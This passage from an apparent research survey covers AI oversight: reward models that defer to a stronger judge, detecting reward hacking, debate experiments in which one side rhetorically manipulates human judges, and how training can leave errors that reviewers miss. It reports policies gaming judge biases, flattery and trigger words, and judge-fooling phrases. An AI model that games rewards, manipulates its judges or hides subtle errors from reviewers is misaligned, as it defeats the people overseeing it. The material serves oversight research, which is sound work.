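Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a system of this kind. Their reward model compares pairs of answers and estimates how much each pair differs from its training data. DeepSeek-R1 judges the unfamiliar pairs, and the reward model judges the rest. On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to R1 raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 89.1%.

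The effect on a trained policy was smaller. When R1 judged 18.3% of the pairs, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, was 29.8%, compared with 28.1% without R1. When a similar number of pairs was chosen at random, the win rate was 28.5%.

This approach can miss many errors, as results on RM-Bench show. On the benchmark's hardest pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time. Sending R1 the most uncertain 44% of the whole benchmark raised that to 65.3%, but having R1 judge every pair raised it to 78.9%. The 13.6-point gap comes entirely from pairs that the reward model was confident enough to judge without R1.

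An answer can look familiar and still exploit a bias that the reward model learned from its training data. Lowering the reward and asking for help both depend on the reward model having low confidence, so neither happens when it is confidently wrong.

### Labeling what the policy writes now

An auditor can label fresh samples of the policy's current answers without relying on the judge's confidence, and an error becomes easier to find this way as it spreads. Suppose 1% of prompts are like the earlier example, with one bad answer for every 30 good ones. Before training, the auditor would need to label about 9,300 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. Once the odds have reached 37:1 in favor of the bad answer, about 300 are enough.

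By then, though, the policy has already learned the error. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose finding such errors in a trial run. The developer first trains a copy of the model against the judge, then has people label a sample of the copy's answers, with extra weight on the rarer ones. The developer uses these labels to correct the judge, then trains the original model.

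Their simplified model shows how many labels this can save. Suppose the judge overrates 100 different bad outputs, which together make up 1% of what the original model writes. Even with 7,100 labels on the model's ordinary outputs, there is at least a 95% chance that strong training will leave the policy writing bad outputs more than a tenth of the time. About 1,500 labels on the weighted sample would find all 100 bad outputs with the same probability. The saving may be smaller in practice, because each label in this model corrects only one output, while a real judge can learn from one example to recognize others.

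Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the method on writing clinical notes and on a task where the judge rewarded flattery. The method reduced reward hacking in both tasks, but the same procedure did not when it used labels on the original model's outputs. The theory behind the weighting assumes the judge's scores are never too far from the truth, which a developer usually can't verify.

When labels are scarce, it helps to choose the ones that will change training most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) studies policies that train on their own majority answers, so the "judge" is a vote among the policy's attempts. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as training reinforced wrong majorities. True answers for a fifth of the problems kept training stable when the researchers chose the problems where the true answer would change the update most, but not when they chose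 at random. Measuring that change requires the true answer, so their practical method trains a small classifier to predict the change.

If five of eight attempts agree on a wrong result and the other three are right, using the true answer reverses the whole update. If all eight agree on the same wrong result, they all earn the same reward with or without the true answer, so the problem gives GRPO no training signal. The policy's most confident errors therefore do no direct harm in this kind of training, but a label can't correct them.

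A developer with a perfect but expensive checker can use it on some of the training steps. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using it on one step in ten was enough to overcome the flaws that had made accuracy level off. Preventing the collapse caused by the trigger word "python" required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct work.

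### When to stop

A developer can also set aside problems with trusted answers and test the policy on them every 25 or 50 steps. The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with majority answers in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward went up. With 200 labeled answers per check, the sampling error is about three points, so a change that large would be obvious.

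Stopping early works because the policy approaches its optimum gradually. FuturixAI set the penalty coefficient to $\beta=0.001$, so a gap of 0.07 would eventually multiply the odds of a bad answer by $e^{70}$. The penalty would not protect against such an error, but after 100 steps the policy was probably still far from its optimum.

After stopping, the developer can return to the last good version of the policy, have people label the kinds of answers that have become more common since that version, and retrain the judge using the answers it overrated as hard negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that retrained judges on the phrases that had fooled them. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong answers that the judge passed fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so the developer has to keep checking when training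 resumes.

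## Debate experiments: when the confident evaluator is a person

When an AI judge is unsure, a pipeline often sends the case to a person and treats the person's verdict as final. This is safe only if people get these cases right, or at least know when they are unsure. But the cases that reach them tend to be hard, and an AI system that argues well can influence the verdict.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker AI, picks the winner. In training, the winner earns the reward, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one.

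### Debates in which one side manipulates the judge

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks could win a debate. Two language models argued about who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times and was told it could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones.

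Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated versions, in which one side's argument and rebuttal used a technique that exploits a known weakness in human judgment while the other side's text stayed the same. The techniques were building the case around facts from the opening (anchoring), adding unneeded length, using technical jargon, and relying on a logical fallacy. Half of the manipulated debates favored the true accusation and half the false one, so the researchers could separate the effect of the persuasion technique from the effect of the accusation being true.

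The study's 369 participants each judged one debate without seeing the original story, and earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit. Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

The judges, who had to choose between two suspects, also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The 107 who rated theirs 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. They did not do meaningfully worse than the rest, because judges overall were right only about 52% of the time. A pipeline that accepted only these confident verdicts would have discarded 71% of the total without becoming more accurate.

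In the manipulated debates, each extra point of confidence raised the odds of siding with the manipulator by 19% (p = .048). Over four points, that doubles the odds, so if judges with a confidence of 3 sided with the manipulator half the time, those with a confidence of 7 would do so two thirds of the time. This is weak evidence that confidence made people easier to manipulate, since the 95% interval starts at no effect and this was one of many exploratory tests. The evidence that confidence failed to identify correct verdicts is stronger.

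The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulator and none away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But reinforcement learning would also select persuasive arguments, with far more attempts. The study manipulated only one side at a time, and the effects might partly cancel out if both debaters learned the same tricks.

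Spotting the manipulation did not help judges find the culprit. About 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulating side, and they sided with it less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%). But they named the right culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. The manipulating side was telling the truth in half of the debates, so distrusting it hurt about as often as it helped.

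The reasons judges gave were more informative than their confidence. Of the judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Easier stories explain part of that gap, and in one story the judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse. But in a story about a stolen necklace, they were right in 29 of 34 verdicts, compared with 4 of 16 for the others. Asking reviewers which evidence decided the case may therefore be more useful than asking how sure they are.

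### Debate compared with a single adviser

Other experiments are more favorable to debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim, and in others a single copy, acting as an adviser, argued for a randomly chosen answer. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence level before and after each session.

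| Method | Right before | Right after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Lower Brier scores are better, and a judge who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25. Debate improved people's scores from slightly worse than 0.25 to slightly better. The single adviser barely changed their accuracy but made their confidence much less reliable. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49.3% kept it.

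Debate was least effective against confident errors. It corrected 61.5% of wrong initial answers when the judge's confidence was 40% or less, but only 33.3% when confidence was above 70%. Judges who were more than 80% confident after a debate were still overconfident.

The comparison between the two methods is probably biased toward debate. All 68 participants worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement. The improvement from before to after a debate is better evidence, though it may not hold for less careful judges.

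In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

The starting accuracy for debate was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. If judges had ignored that belief and guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen to 50%, which would account for more than half of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than chance.

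Carro and colleagues found that highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than others, but Liu and colleagues did not. The studies used different topics, debaters and judges, so it isn't clear why their results differed. A debater defending a true scientific claim may have been able to draw on a large body of supporting facts, while the detective stories gave both sides the same few clues. A developer can't assume that human confidence will be informative on a new task just because it was on an old one.

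### When the judge is a weaker AI

An AI can also judge a debate, and is much cheaper than a human judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming and logic problems with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

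The critic helped in three of five combinations of debater and judge. In those three, the judge passed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique changed almost nothing.

In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often stopped checking the work. When GPT-OSS-20B judged without a critic, it worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, because the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily test in advance whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

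Carro and colleagues also found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

Giving reviewers time to check the facts might keep arguments from misleading them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They gave an initial probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers had told them that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

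After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But confidence in wrong answers also rose in the second group of participants, who earned $15 for each right answer.

Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer can include many true statements, so someone who checks its statements one at a time may confirm most of them, grow more confident in the conclusion, and miss the one that makes it wrong.

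The participants' final answers were right on 73% to 74% of the questions, so accepting every GPT-4 answer would have worked just as well. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers was right on 73%. The group was small, but verdicts like theirs are more useful for checking an AI because they are independent of its answer.

If a reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's answer is right 73% of the time, and the two make unrelated errors, the reviewer would disagree with 73% of the AI's wrong answers. The AI would be wrong 47% of the time when they disagree and right 89% of the time when they agree. A reviewer who always follows the AI would be right 75% of the time but would never catch its errors.

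An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that good calibration can also come from following the AI. The researchers gave 192 people four questions each and let them ask a chatbot about them. The chatbot's initial answers were right on three of the four. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. They did better when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, but their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the other half. The participants who had not read the arguments trusted the chatbot more, which improved their score because the chatbot was usually right. To find out whether reviewers can catch confident errors, a developer therefore needs to measure their accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong.

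### Irving's proposal for systematic human error

A debate can break a complicated claim down into smaller questions, so that a person has to answer only a few of them. If people consistently get some of these questions wrong, a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward those. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a way to limit the damage. Irving works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI.

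The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl[\text{the human answer to } x \text{ is wrong}\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a question and $\mu$ describes how often each question comes up. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob chooses a set of questions that covers at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob can reject the human answer and replace it with any other.

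Alice therefore wins only if its argument holds whichever answers Bob replaces. If people are wrong on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of questions, the questions they get wrong are one of the sets Bob could have chosen. An argument that holds for every such set also holds for the actual human errors, even though nobody has identified them.

With 10,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, Bob can reject up to 100 answers. If Alice's case rests on a single answer, Bob rejects it and wins. If her case needs only a majority of 300 separate answers, Bob can't reject enough of them, so Alice still wins. The drawback is that a true claim will lose if its only proof depends on one human judgment.

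A list of rejected questions could be too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, to decide for each question whether to reject the human answer. A random sample of questions would show whether Cliff rejects too many. Cliff would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard.

The choice of $\mu$ raises a more basic problem. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but in a debate the debaters influence which questions come up. In the example, that 1% is 100 questions, and if the debaters ask only those, people will be wrong every time. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume a limit on how often people get those wrong.

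Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how an experiment could set $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answer. One of the two options Irving gave was to have larger and more expert teams spend more time on some of the questions. This misses any errors the experts share, so the true error rate may be higher than the measured one.

The other option is to raise $\varepsilon$ until the method stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". It sets $\varepsilon$ by what keeps the method useful, and people's actual error rate may be higher. If people are wrong on 3% of questions but debate stops being useful when $\varepsilon$ is above 1%, Bob can't reject all the wrong answers and the guarantee no longer holds.

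Dai also pointed out that only a tiny fraction of the questions may matter for one hard claim. If only 80 of the 10,000 questions bear on it, Bob can reject all 80, and Alice loses even when the claim is true. Irving's reply did not address this objection. The problem affects the method's usefulness more than its safety, because it makes true claims fail.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected that human errors have causes, such as fatigue, time pressure and manipulation, and that manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. The experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this point, because a change in wording changed some of the verdicts even though the facts of each story stayed the same. An $\varepsilon$ measured on plainly worded questions could therefore be too low for questions worded by a skilled debater.

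### Errors that survive human review

Training can also change which errors reach reviewers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper, considers AI agents that do safety research under human review. Training rewards the agents when reviewers approve of their work, so it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves mostly the ones they are least likely to catch.

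Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 reports contain an error. The error is plain in 90 of them, and reviewers catch 90% of these. It is subtle in the other ten, and reviewers catch 10%. They find 82 errors in all and miss 18. Training then removes nine tenths of the plain errors, while the subtle ones double because reports that contain them usually win approval.

After training, only 29 reports contain an error, 9 plain and 20 subtle. Reviewers find about 10 of these errors and miss about 19, slightly more than they missed before, although the fall in caught errors from 82 to 10 looks like a great improvement. A developer who assumed that reviewers still caught 82% of errors would infer from the 10 they found that they had missed only about two.

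Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument without measurements, and they note that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch. How fast the problem grows would depend on whether training makes subtle errors more common or only leaves them in place. But the argument is a good reason for developers to remeasure reviewers' accuracy on the model's latest work after each major round of training. Planted errors can help, but they test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. Experts may find others by examining a few randomly chosen reports in depth.

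### How much a confident person's verdict should count

AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as an open question whether training should give more weight to verdicts in which human raters express more confidence. A developer could do this by comparing each rater's verdicts with one another, or by giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters.

The experiments above suggest using the accuracy that a developer has measured at each confidence level, and not the confidence itself. If raters make independent errors and each verdict has a probability $p$ of being right, Bayes' rule gives it a weight of

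$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For example, one rater prefers response A with 95% confidence, and three prefer response B with 70% confidence each. If we weight each verdict by the log-odds of its stated confidence, A wins with 2.94 against a total of 2.54 for B. But if, on cases with known answers, verdicts stated at 95% were right half the time and those stated at 70% were right 65% of the time, weights based on those accuracy rates give A 0 and B a total of 1.86, so B wins.

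Measuring accuracy to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 cases with known answers at each confidence level. Few projects can test every rater on that many, so most would have to group raters. The cases should include persuasive wrong answers, because confidence that is reliable on plain cases may be useless on persuasive ones.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version of DPO that does not use stated confidence. It gives a comparison more weight when the more reliable annotators agree on it. This reduces the effect of one overconfident annotator, but if an answer fools all the annotators, the wrong label gets the most weight.

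Pooling verdicts can still help. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, groups of people who used weighted voting were right 45.8% of the time before a debate and 65.3% after it, the best result of any group method. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, people in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when those with the right answer had been more confident. A pipeline should therefore record each person's verdict before any discussion.

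Low confidence is still a good reason to get a second opinion. Carro et al. and Rahman et al. both found that debate helped less confident judges more than confident ones. But people make confident errors too, so a pipeline should also send a random sample of confident human verdicts to another reviewer, who sees neither the earlier verdict nor the AI's answer.
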